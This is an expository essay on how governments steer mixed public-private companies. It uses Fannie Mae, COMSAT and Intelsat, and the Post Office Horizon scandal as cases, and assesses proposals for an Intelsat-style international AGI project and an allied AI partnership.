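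The subsidy grew with the companies. CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put the total, which included the federally chartered home loan banks, at $23 billion in 2003, up from $13.6 billion in 2000. Crippen had pointed out that Congress could give home buyers the same benefits and shareholders less, for example by limiting how many mortgages the companies held or by auctioning the charter. Congress did neither, and the government owned no shares through which to recover part of the profit.

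### Earnings targets and executive pay

Fannie Mae's regulator was the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), a small agency within the Department of Housing and Urban Development. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) covers 1998 to mid-2004, when the company reported very smooth growth and hit its earnings-per-share targets exactly, quarter after quarter. OFHEO concluded that senior managers had produced these results artificially, partly through improper accounting. It estimated that the errors had inflated reported income and capital by $10.6 billion.

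Fannie Mae's managers had a personal reason to smooth earnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Problems at Fannie Mae* identifies three pay plans that depended on earnings per share, and reports OFHEO's finding that much of the improper accounting served to reach the earnings level that triggered the largest bonuses. The chief executive, Franklin Raines, received $90 million over the six years to 2003. Of this, $52 million depended directly on earnings targets, according to a press report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of Fannie*. In *Senate Hearing 109-1057*, a speaker complained that even the head of internal auditing, whose job was to check the accounts, promoted Raines's goal of doubling earnings per share.

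Fannie Mae agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. According to the charges against Raines and two other executives, published by OFHEO's successor, the company had spent over $1 billion correcting its accounts by December 2006 (FHFA 2023). Raines denied wrongdoing and settled without admitting any, and in 2012 a federal judge dismissed shareholders' claims against him. The Congressional Research Service saw no sign that Fannie Mae's accounting had hidden a failing business, as the energy company Enron's had.

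Despite the public charter, these plans paid managers for raising earnings per share, which does not measure whether mortgages are cheaper or whether poorer families can buy homes. A manager could become rich without improving either, and would lose money by passing more of the subsidy on to home buyers. The board approved the plans, so it could have tied the bonuses to the public mission instead.

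### Lobbying against the regulator

OFHEO was badly placed to restrain the companies. The Center for Public Integrity notes that bank regulators raise their own money, but OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget, and the companies lobbied Congress intensively. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, concluded that they had used their political power for decades to fend off effective regulation. They spent $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008. Government Executive's *Pressing the Regulators* (2011) adds that their employees and political committees gave $15 million to federal election campaigns.

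The companies' political spending reached both parties. ProPublica reports that Freddie Mac alone paid $11.7 million to 52 outside lobbyists and consultants in 2006, while it was fighting tighter regulation. Many of them never had to register, so official lobbying totals understate the effort. According to Connecticut Public (2008), Freddie Mac's lobbyists held more than 75 fundraising events for members of one House committee over eighteen months, and the company later paid a record $3.8 million fine to the Federal Election Commission. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac wielded big clout in Washington* reports that charitable giving extended the companies' influence to nearly every congressional district.

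Other financial companies lobbied hard too, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had more at stake in Washington than most because part of their profit came from charters that Congress could amend at any time. Their public mission also let them present an attack on their privileges as an attack on home ownership.

The regulator, OFHEO, had some power, and after the accounting scandal it capped the mortgages that Fannie Mae could hold. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that when the mortgage market began to fail in August 2007, Fannie Mae's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, asked OFHEO to relax the cap. The request put the agency in a difficult position, because the companies were supposed to support the mortgage market in bad times, but doing so meant adding risk when they were least able to bear it.

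### The takeover of 2008 and its cost

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had very little capital to absorb losses. At the end of 2007 they owned or guaranteed about $75 of mortgages for each dollar of capital, so a loss of 1.3 percent on those mortgages would have used up all their capital. House prices fell, homeowners defaulted, and in September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) placed both companies in conservatorship, taking over the powers of their boards and shareholders while the companies stayed in business. Congress had created the FHFA that July with stronger powers than its predecessor, OFHEO.

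Investors had been right about the guarantee. The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses and eventually paid in about $191 billion. In exchange, it received senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares, and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Existing shareholders kept their shares but lost their influence over the companies.

The companies at first owed the Treasury a fixed dividend. In 2012 the government replaced it with a claim on nearly all of their profits, known as the net worth sweep. By 2019 the Treasury had received about $301 billion, $110 billion more than it had paid in. Before the rescue, by contrast, shareholders collected the profits while taxpayers carried the risk. The surplus does not make the rescue a good investment, because it excludes interest and the Treasury took on enormous risks in 2008 that no private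 investor would accept.

The dividends did not reduce what the companies owe. Since 2019 the companies have kept their profits to rebuild capital, while the Treasury's claim has grown to roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. The same article reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $812 million to shareholders who had sued over the sweep. A state that takes control of a mixed company still has to take its private co-owners into account, though the award is far smaller than the dividends.

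### Housing goals or the profit motive

Critics of public intervention blame the housing goals. HUD raised the main goal from 40 percent of the companies' mortgage purchases in 1996 to 55 percent in 2007, and the companies could hardly meet such targets without accepting weaker borrowers. *The Role of Government Affordable Housing Policy* (2009), a Republican staff report from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, traces the housing bubble to federal efforts to widen home ownership, beginning with these two companies. R Street (2016), a free-market think tank, calls the Inquiry Commission political and accuses it of misleading the public. The Commission did split along party lines, with all four Republican appointees dissenting.

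The Commission's majority found that the goals contributed only marginally to the companies' risky purchases. In its account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relaxed their standards to satisfy stock market analysts, regain market share and secure generous pay, then cited public support for home ownership as a justification. They expanded their risky business in 2005 and 2006, after Wall Street firms had entered the market. The Commission also found that, among borrowers with similarly low credit scores at the end of 2008, about 6 percent of those with Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac mortgages were seriously behind on payments, compared with 28 percent of those whose mortgages other financial firms had packaged into securities. It concluded that the two companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

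The timing supports the Commission's view. Lenders with no housing goals expanded risky lending earlier and further, which is hard to explain if the goals were the main force. The comparison of defaults is weaker evidence, since borrowers with the same credit score can differ in income or deposit size. The goals could also have added to the pressure without starting it, because a risky mortgage could both count towards a housing goal and raise earnings. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which motive was stronger for managers.

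The disagreement over whether the goals or the bonuses caused the losses matters less for the design of mixed companies than it might seem. The Republican staff wrote that the companies "privatized their profits but socialized their risk", and the Commission's majority called their business model deeply flawed because it joined private shareholders to federal backing and a public mission. Both explanations also depend on thin capital, since the companies could have survived their losses if they had held more of it.

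### Plans to sell shares in 2025 and 2026

The conservatorship was meant to be temporary but has lasted eighteen years. Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration was considering selling 5 to 15 percent of the companies' stock, which would have raised about $30 billion at a combined value of around $500 billion. By February 2026, Bill Pulte, the head of the FHFA, was saying of a share sale that "we don't have to do that" (Murray, 2026, *Federal Housing Chief Signals Administration May Skip Fannie, Freddie IPOs*). In June, President Trump said he was still thinking about a sale but was in no hurry.

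In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to address the ownership of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the companies' shares then fell by more than 20 percent, according to Reuters' *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent*. By mid-November, Pascus described the privatization effort as a failure (2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie*).

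The implicit guarantee is one reason a sale is so difficult. Delouya reports that many experts warn investors would demand higher returns, and mortgage rates would rise, if the government stopped backing the companies. The government could continue the guarantee and charge for it, but borrowers might end up paying the fee. An administration risks being blamed for more expensive mortgages if it ends the arrangement and faces no comparable penalty for leaving it alone.

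Before 2008 private shareholders had too much influence over the companies, but government control has produced a different conflict. Pulte dismissed many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards while remaining the companies' regulator. KIOS reports that federal law bars the head of the FHFA from holding any office at either company, though the agency maintains that he has the authority. The OECD's advice to separate ownership from regulation applies almost exactly to this situation. Nobody inside the companies is now in a position to refuse the administration, and Pulte has cited a decision to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds as an answer to voters' worries about the cost of housing.

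### Why the President's directors did not prevent this

Presidential appointees sat on Fannie Mae's board for nearly all of the time that the company was managing its earnings. They did no better than the other directors, since the company's regulator, OFHEO, found that the board had contributed to the problems by failing to act independently of management. Directors elected by shareholders also missed or tolerated accounting that eventually cost those shareholders heavily.

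The President's five appointees could not outvote the other thirteen directors, but that explains only part of the failure. They could still have demanded documents, alerted the regulator or resigned in public. To do so they needed information that did not come from the managers, and the charter gave them no staff to collect it. It also gave them no veto and no separate duty to the public. They owed the company the same loyalty as every other director, and the President could replace them after a year.

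The President may also not have wanted his appointees to object to the companies' growth. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush both set ambitious targets for home ownership, and that growth helped to meet them. An appointee who shared the President's aims would have had little reason to oppose buying more mortgages, and one from the homebuilding industry would have had even less.

The Bush administration stopped filling the presidentially appointed board seats in 2004 because it wanted to weaken the impression that the government stood behind the companies. The seats were empty by the time the companies took their largest risks, so the case cannot show whether public directors would have resisted the risky purchases of 2005 and 2006. It does suggest that the appointments increased the subsidy, since investors could take them as one more sign of federal backing and lend to the companies more cheaply.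 Congress abolished the five seats in 2008.

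## COMSAT and Intelsat: directors appointed by the President

Congress put presidential appointees on the board of a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), six years before it turned Fannie Mae into a shareholder-owned company. COMSAT built a system of satellites to carry telephone calls and television between continents, and represented the United States in Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the system. Some researchers now propose Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.

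### A compromise over who should own the satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite system. The Kennedy administration did not want an AT&T monopoly but could not agree on the alternative. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department wanted it to avoid a monopoly.

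Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, describes the resulting law as a compromise. Congress let the telephone and telegraph carriers take part but refused to hand the system to them alone, and it rejected any form of government ownership. Lee Loevinger, then at the Justice Department, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the bill had almost stalled in the Senate when he suggested letting the President appoint some of the directors. He believed that this did as much as anything to break the deadlock. He may have overstated the importance of his own idea, but if he was right, the seats were at least partly a way to win votes. That might explain why the law gives the appointed directors so little guidance.

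The US Congress, in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, gave COMSAT fifteen directors.

| Who chose the directors | Seats | Term | Limits on shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President, with the Senate's consent | 3 | Three years, staggered | The government held no shares |
| Carriers that owned shares | 6 | One year | No more than half the voting shares between them |
| Other shareholders | 6 | One year | No more than 10 percent each |

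No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats. The Act described COMSAT as a for-profit company, not a government agency, but it also set public aims, including service to poorer countries and charges that reflected the savings from the new technology. Investors wanted more shares than were on sale, and COMSAT raised $200 million.

The President appointed three of the fifteen directors, a smaller fraction than at Fannie Mae, but those three could have decided a vote if the carriers' six directors opposed the other shareholders' six. The two groups had reason to disagree, since AT&T also had an interest in the undersea cables that competed with satellites. Ted Westfall, interviewed for COMSAT History, had no doubt that the carriers' directors had a conflict of interest.

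The carriers' directors sometimes stepped aside. Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's first president, recalled in another COMSAT History interview that they would abstain from discussing exactly how the company should enter the domestic market. This was a sensible way to handle the conflict, but it removed the possible tie. When the carriers' directors abstained, the six shareholder directors could outvote the three presidential ones whenever the six agreed.

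### Whom a presidential director serves

The Act sets out how the President appoints three directors and how long they serve, but it gives them no duties, staff or powers beyond those of the other twelve. It also does not make clear to whom they owe loyalty or what they may tell the government. Herman Schwartz wrote about government-appointed directors in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965, when COMSAT was still new.

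On matters the Act did not cover, District of Columbia company law applied. Later decisions from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, did not bind COMSAT but show how courts tend to treat directors chosen by a particular party. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) cites a 1987 ruling that directors elected by a special class of shareholders owe that class no special duty. An earlier ruling held that sitting on two boards does not reduce a director's duty to either. By the same reasoning, COMSAT's presidential directors owed loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, and no additional duty to the President or the public.

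The President's appointees had one good argument for looking beyond profit, but it did not give them a distinct job because the other twelve directors could make it too. The Act allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to stop COMSAT from acting against the public aims that Congress had set. A director who voted for an unprofitable link to a poor country could therefore claim to be keeping the company within the law.

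The Act required COMSAT to report to the President and Congress every year and to keep the State Department informed of its foreign negotiations. No provision covered whether a presidential director should pass on anything else, such as a plan to raise prices that the board had discussed in private. A director's loyalty normally includes keeping the company's confidences, so a cautious appointee would stay silent, and the government would learn little from the appointment.

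It is unclear how much a clearer duty would have helped. Moscow points out in *The Representative Director Problem* that shareholders elect such directors to protect the shareholders' interests, whatever the doctrine of undivided loyalty requires, and he wants the law to be more realistic. Gelter and Helleringer (2015) are more sceptical about legal duties in general. They argue that it matters little whose interests directors are legally required to pursue, because courts in most countries rarely enforce the requirement. If they are right, a statute requiring public directors to serve the public would still need to be enforced in some other way.

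Defence contracting suggests that government directors can have a real effect. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, describes hundreds of companies where the government installs former spies and military officers to protect vital projects from disloyal influences. They run the business without shareholder oversight and put security before profit. Unlike COMSAT's presidential appointees, who had three votes and were expected to be useful only in a general way, these directors have a specific job and the authority to do it.

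### The government directors of the Union Pacific

Congress had an older example in the Union Pacific Railroad, which built the eastern part of the first transcontinental line in the 1860s with federal land and loans. An 1864 law let the President appoint five of the company's twenty directors. They could not own the railway's shares, at least one of them sat on every committee, and they had to answer questions from the Secretary of the Interior. On paper, they were in a stronger position than COMSAT's presidential directors a century later, because they had both access to information and a clear route for reporting it.

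The government directors on the Union Pacific's board did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal. Insiders at the railway controlled a construction company of that name and had the railway pay it inflated prices, which moved money from a publicly subsidised business to themselves. One government director, the congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares and held them in his son-in-law's name. The House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

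The five public directors could report on a contract but could not stop it, since the other fifteen directors could outvote them. Their reports also depended on somebody in Washington being willing to act, at a time when several members of Congress had taken Crédit Mobilier shares. Brooks's case also shows that the people a public director is supposed to watch can buy off the director.

### What a public-interest director would need

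COMSAT, the Union Pacific and Fannie Mae suggest that a director appointed by the President would first need a distinct duty, written into the company's charter, to have any real effect. The charter would also have to explicitly permit the director to report certain things to a named public body. Without these provisions, the director's safest course is to behave like the rest of the board.

The second is information that does not come from management. COMSAT's corporate secretary, Jerry Breslow, said in a COMSAT History interview that he prepared, edited and assembled the papers for board meetings. Any company needs someone to do this, but a part-time director with only those papers will mostly see the questions management chooses to raise. A small independent staff with the right to demand documents and question employees would help. It would matter even more at an AI company, where a director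 would need expert help to judge whether the safety tests on a new model were adequate.

The director also needs some power over decisions. A veto is the strongest form, but it lets one appointee paralyse a company and gives whoever controls the appointment a way to apply political pressure. A power to delay is less dangerous. If two public directors could hold up a decision for sixty days and publish their reasons, a regulator or legislature would have time to intervene, and the company would lose only time. A sixty-day delay can still hurt a company in a fast-moving industry, so the power should probably cover only a short list of decisions, such as releasing a model or selling the company.

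None of this helps if the President appoints people who are not interested in using it. The White House (1975) announced that Gerald Ford was reappointing Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors, to COMSAT's board. A later White House announcement, *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board*, named a television producer who had been Washington editor of *National Review*. Both may have been good directors, but the law did not require knowledge of satellites or a record of protecting the public, and a President could use the seats to reward friends. Selecting the board representatives in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on large AI companies would raise the same problem.

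*Public Law 91-3*, passed by the US Congress in 1969, changed the rules for electing COMSAT's directors but kept the three seats filled by presidential appointment. Those seats lasted until March 2000, when the provisions on the board ceased to have effect, according to the U.S. Code.

### The government's real levers over COMSAT

Congress gave the government strong powers over COMSAT, but most of them did not work through the board. After the first share issue, the company needed the FCC's approval to sell more shares or to borrow. The FCC also regulated its charges, approved the technical design of its satellites and could order it to extend the system. The President supervised its dealings with foreign governments, and NASA supplied the rockets, on which the government had a monopoly.

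These powers make it hard to credit the presidential directors with what went well. The most important early choice was the type of satellite. AT&T had been working on satellites in medium orbits that move across the sky. These would have been quicker to deploy between the United States and Europe, but they needed expensive ground stations that poorer countries could not easily afford. The government wanted satellites in a high orbit that stay above one point on the equator, because the ground stations were simpler and a few satellites could serve the whole world, and its preference prevailed. Forethought attributes this to the aims of the State Department, NASA and the military, all of which could press their case more directly than through the three presidential directors.

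The government acted partly out of self-interest, since it wanted to win over newly independent countries before the Soviet Union did. Even so, poorer countries got a system that AT&T had little commercial reason to build for them.

### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* identifies COMSAT as the dominant participant in the negotiations. Members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. COMSAT, a profit-making company, was both the American member and the manager of the whole system, which it hired other companies to build.

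Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that new members would never push it below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without its support.

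America's allies had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement, which the three non-European allies could supply. A united Europe, with roughly 31 percent of the votes, could therefore delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently. COMSAT's presidential directors never had this kind of power. Members took most decisions unanimously, which could mean that the allies had real influence or that they saw no point in forcing votes they would lose.

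The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no comparable technology and the United States promised to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, after COMSAT recorded the approval of 54 nations. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, no matter how much the United States used the system, and required COMSAT to give up managing Intelsat by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while a board of governors, whose votes were based on shares, supervised daily business.

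Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time for the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly for over a decade. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took away much of its business. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Forethought argues that developed countries then lost interest in supporting it. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win over poorer countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

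### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites this history as proof that several governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill bases a draft treaty on it. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

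The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote.

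A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought explains in its introduction to the series that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions makes the plan easier for the US government to accept and less likely to become bureaucratic. Those decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what limits to place on its goals and loyalties. These decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

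If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the treaty didn't count their non-voting equity, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Only the second condition, the need for five other founders, would restrain it. MacAskill's summary includes that condition, but his draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds share of votes. One added sentence could fix this, but a government that wanted fewer constraints could leave the draft as it is.

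The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding member would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and the weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeded. They go well beyond anything in the Intelsat agreements, and they would have to work against the United States government while half the machines were on its territory.

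MacAskill supports the plan mainly because he thinks that a project without close rivals could slow down or pause at a dangerous moment, and that a coalition would prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks and balances, because each member would fear domination by the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators.

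The project's main advantage is a monopoly that gives its owners time to be careful. The strongest objection is that this monopoly is also the main danger, because it removes the competitors, customers and independent laboratories that could resist the owners. MacAskill lists concentration of power among his doubts, along with worse decisions and bureaucracy. His answer about coalitions is persuasive for decisions that need a coalition, but less so for everyday management, where one government would have a permanent majority. An ambitious president could do a great deal through appointments, security clearances and access to the models before anybody called a vote.

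### Belfield's allied public-private partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He mentions Intelsat only in passing and mainly compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds under a US-led programme that several allies help fund. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

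The partnership would start with a pilot, buying the next generation of chips, building a computing cluster in the United States and training one frontier model. If the pilot went well, the partnership would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield considers giving each country a vote, or weighting votes by contribution, but thinks the United States would not accept the risk of deadlock or of being outvoted. He expects the United States to make the decisions itself, after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

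He gives three reasons why the United States should include them anyway. They could share costs he expected to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and they control resources the United States lacks, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce advanced chips. A joint project would also be harder to run in secret, which might lead to better decisions and reassure rival states that no surprise attack was coming.

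Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and several assume that allies would restrain the American government if it consulted them. The allies' only real sanction would be to leave, and Belfield doubts that those in East Asia could manage without American military protection. The chips the allies had helped to provide would also be on American soil by the time a serious dispute arose.

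In this respect his design is closer to a national project than its name suggests. In their Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see a high risk that a purely American project would lead to loss of control over AI, war or the lock-in of a bad political order. They see some benefits, including central safeguards and less spread of dangerous capabilities, but they list authoritarian power grabs among the ways it could fail. They were not assessing an allied partnership, and allied scrutiny might reduce some of these risks, though this seems less likely when the allies cannot vote.

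### Where the satellite comparison fails

The comparison with Intelsat is reasonable on one point, because the United States had a commanding lead in a strategic technology and agreed to share it on terms that favoured itself but still benefited its partners. The interim agreements came only two years after the Act of 1962, partly because there were few negotiators and they postponed the hardest questions.

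Forethought discusses several differences between satellites and AGI. AGI could be worth far more, which might make allies keener to join, but it would also have more important military uses, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it. Armed forces in the 1960s could keep classified messages on their own satellites and leave Intelsat to the public, but a general-purpose AI system is harder to divide in this way. Governments also paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every rocket, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the chips. The United States also needs its allies' technology more than it did then, which gives them a stronger bargaining position.

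Intelsat's members could renegotiate in 1969 because the United States expected its technical lead to shrink, and they could later build regional systems or lay cables. An AGI project that banned rival training runs would deliberately close off such alternatives. MacAskill's draft promises a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the American lead had grown by then, the allies would be asking for a larger say when they had the least to offer in return. This may be too pessimistic, since MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, allow that competitors might soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first.

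*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes keeping development in private companies with shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and a government framework for responsible development. It argues that this would be more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. This model would avoid putting all development under one government, and foreigners could share in the profits without a treaty. But scattered shareholders rarely control a company, and people with no money to invest would get no dividends or votes. The public's influence would again depend on what regulators could require and who sat on the board.

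## The Post Office: a state-owned company and its faulty software

The British state owns the Post Office outright, so its failures cannot be blamed on private shareholders, as Fannie Mae's partly can. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted about 1,000 people who had run or worked in its branches, largely because faulty accounting software made it look as if they had lost or stolen money. The company brought many of these prosecutions itself, and for years the ministers who acted as its shareholder repeated its assurances that the software worked.

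The Department for Business and Trade (2024), which oversees the Post Office, gave its account of this failure in its closing statement to a public inquiry. The Department admits a good deal, but it is an interested party and places most of the blame on the company and on officials below ministerial level.

### How a software error became a debt

Postmasters run most Post Office branches under contract, much as franchisees run shops. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. A branch that began the week with £5,000, took in £20,000 and paid out £18,000 should have £7,000 left. If a fault stopped Horizon from recording a £2,000 payment, it would calculate £9,000, and the branch would appear £2,000 short although no money was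 missing.

The Post Office treated such shortfalls as the postmaster's debt and often did not look for the cause. When postmasters called for help, staff falsely told many of them that nobody else had a problem with Horizon. The Department believes someone at head office must have written this line, because postmasters in different parts of the country heard the same thing.

Some postmasters repaid money they had never taken. Others could not pay and signed accounts stating that the cash was there, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Second Sight, investigators the Post Office later hired, told a parliamentary committee in 2015 that the Post Office commonly charged people with both theft and false accounting, then dropped the theft charge in return for a guilty plea. In the cases it had examined, Second Sight had not seen enough evidence to support a theft charge. Some of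 the plea deals also barred postmasters from criticising Horizon in public, and the Post Office could cite the resulting convictions as proof that the system was reliable.

The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* attributes the figure of 1,000 convictions to the inquiry's first volume. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead reports that prosecutors charged about 1,000 people and failed to convict 50 to 60 of them. About 236 went to prison. The inquiry found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

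### From the branch to the minister

The business secretary holds the Post Office's shares for the state and delegates most of the work to a junior minister. Until 2018, the Department had no policy team for the company and relied on a specialist unit, the Shareholder Executive. The unit was part of the Department until 2016, when its staff moved to UK Government Investments (UKGI), a company owned by the Treasury.

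| Link in the chain | Task | Main source of information about Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Post Office managers | Run the company | Staff, lawyers and Fujitsu |
| Board | Question the managers | The managers |
| Shareholder's representative on the board, from 2012 | Watch the company for the government and challenge its managers | Board papers and the managers |
| Shareholder Executive, later UKGI | Oversee the company and advise ministers | The Post Office |
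| Junior minister | Oversee policy and answer to Parliament | The Shareholder Executive or UKGI, and letters from MPs |
| Business secretary | Act as shareholder | The junior minister and officials |

The Post Office had many layers of oversight, but nearly all of them depended on what its managers chose to tell the board and the government. Adding another layer does little if it has no independent source of information.

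The shareholder's representative was an official from the Shareholder Executive, or later UKGI, who sat on the board as an ordinary director. This official had a recognised route for reporting to the government, which COMSAT's presidential directors lacked, but like them owed loyalty to the company. The representative therefore had to help run the business while also checking it for its owner. The role did not exist before the Post Office separated from Royal Mail, the letter-delivery company, in 2012. Until then, Royal Mail's board loosely supervised the Post Office, and the government had no representative on that board.

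Ministers deliberately kept their distance from the company. In July 1999, as Horizon was being installed in branches, the junior minister Kim Howells told Parliament that the Post Office's contracts and arrangements with postmasters were matters for its board and managers. In Hart and colleagues' economic model, a public manager needs the government's approval before cutting costs in a way that does harm, but Howells's policy left the Post Office's managers free to pass unexplained losses on to postmasters without anyone's approval.

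There were good reasons for this policy. About a hundred ministers share responsibility for more than 400 agencies and public bodies, and few of these ministers have run a large business. A minister who takes operational decisions may be tempted to favour a party or a constituency, as the politically appointed chairmen of Italy's state banks apparently did. Capable people may also refuse to join a board that politicians constantly overrule. The witnesses at the inquiry largely agreed that the arm's-length model was still right, and the Department argues that direct management would have caused worse problems.

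However, the model never barred ministers from intervening. The Department accepts that officials often advised ministers as if the line between strategy and operations were rigid, even though a pattern of possible wrongful convictions was plainly more than an operational matter.

### The Clarke advice and the Second Sight reports

By 2012 several MPs were pressing the Post Office about postmasters in their constituencies, and the company hired Second Sight to investigate, promising it unrestricted access to documents. Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 stated that it had "so far found no evidence of system-wide (systemic) problems" with the Horizon software. The finding was provisional and based on four cases. Company managers used it to reassure the board, including the shareholder's representative, Susannah Storey, and over time they turned it into a claim that independent experts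 had confirmed Horizon's reliability.

Jo Swinson, the responsible minister, made a reassuring statement to Parliament on 9 July. Six days later the Post Office received a memo from a lawyer, Simon Clarke, warning that its key witness in Horizon prosecutions was no longer credible. The warning cast doubt on past convictions, and a prosecutor has a continuing duty to disclose such doubts to the people it has prosecuted.

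Post Office managers did not share the Clarke advice promptly or fully with one another or with the board, and they did not give it to the Shareholder Executive. In March 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, wrote to Swinson that the company had reviewed its cases and found no reason to think any conviction unsafe, and repeated this in person. Swinson told the inquiry that Vennells had known about the problem with the witness since 2013. The Department calls the assurance false but leaves it to the inquiry to decide whether Vennells knew it was false.

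Second Sight's later reports did reach officials at the Shareholder Executive, but the officials passed on the Post Office's summaries without checking them against the reports. They also failed to tell Swinson about Second Sight's evidence to the parliamentary committee, including its statement that it had seen no sign that Post Office investigators had ever considered whether Horizon might be at fault.

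When the company decided to end Second Sight's work in early 2015, officials drafted a paper to ask for Swinson's approval. Richard Callard of the Shareholder Executive rewrote it to ask her only to "note" a change of approach. He had earlier told her that Second Sight had "gone native" and was siding with the postmasters. Swinson now thinks "gone native" may have been a better description of the officials. The officials and the board also had serious concerns about Vennells's ability as chief executive, partly because of Horizon, but did not tell Swinson.

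The evidence suggests several reasons why these officials defended the company they were supposed to question. Most had a background in finance and concentrated on the company's commercial performance. They worked closely with its managers, and they assumed that a public body would tell the truth. Like the ministers, they were reassured by the convictions, which seemed to show that the courts had examined Horizon many times and found it sound. But the convictions offered much less independent confirmation than ministers supposed, because the courts had often relied on evidence from the Post Office and Fujitsu, and some defendants had pleaded guilty without a full test of the software.

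### The Swift Review

Swinson's successor, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, was more sceptical. She distrusted the official advice after hearing from MPs who knew the postmasters, and in September 2015 she asked the Post Office's incoming chairman, Tim Parker, to look into possible miscarriages of justice. Parker commissioned a review from a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, whose report criticised the company's handling of prosecutions.

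When Parker, the chairman, wrote to Neville-Rolfe in March 2016, he described "initial" findings without mentioning that he already had the Swift Review or that it criticised the prosecutions. He did not show the review to his board either. He told the inquiry that the company's chief lawyer, Jane MacLeod, had advised him not to share it, on the grounds that it was legally privileged or that somebody might obtain it through a freedom of information request.

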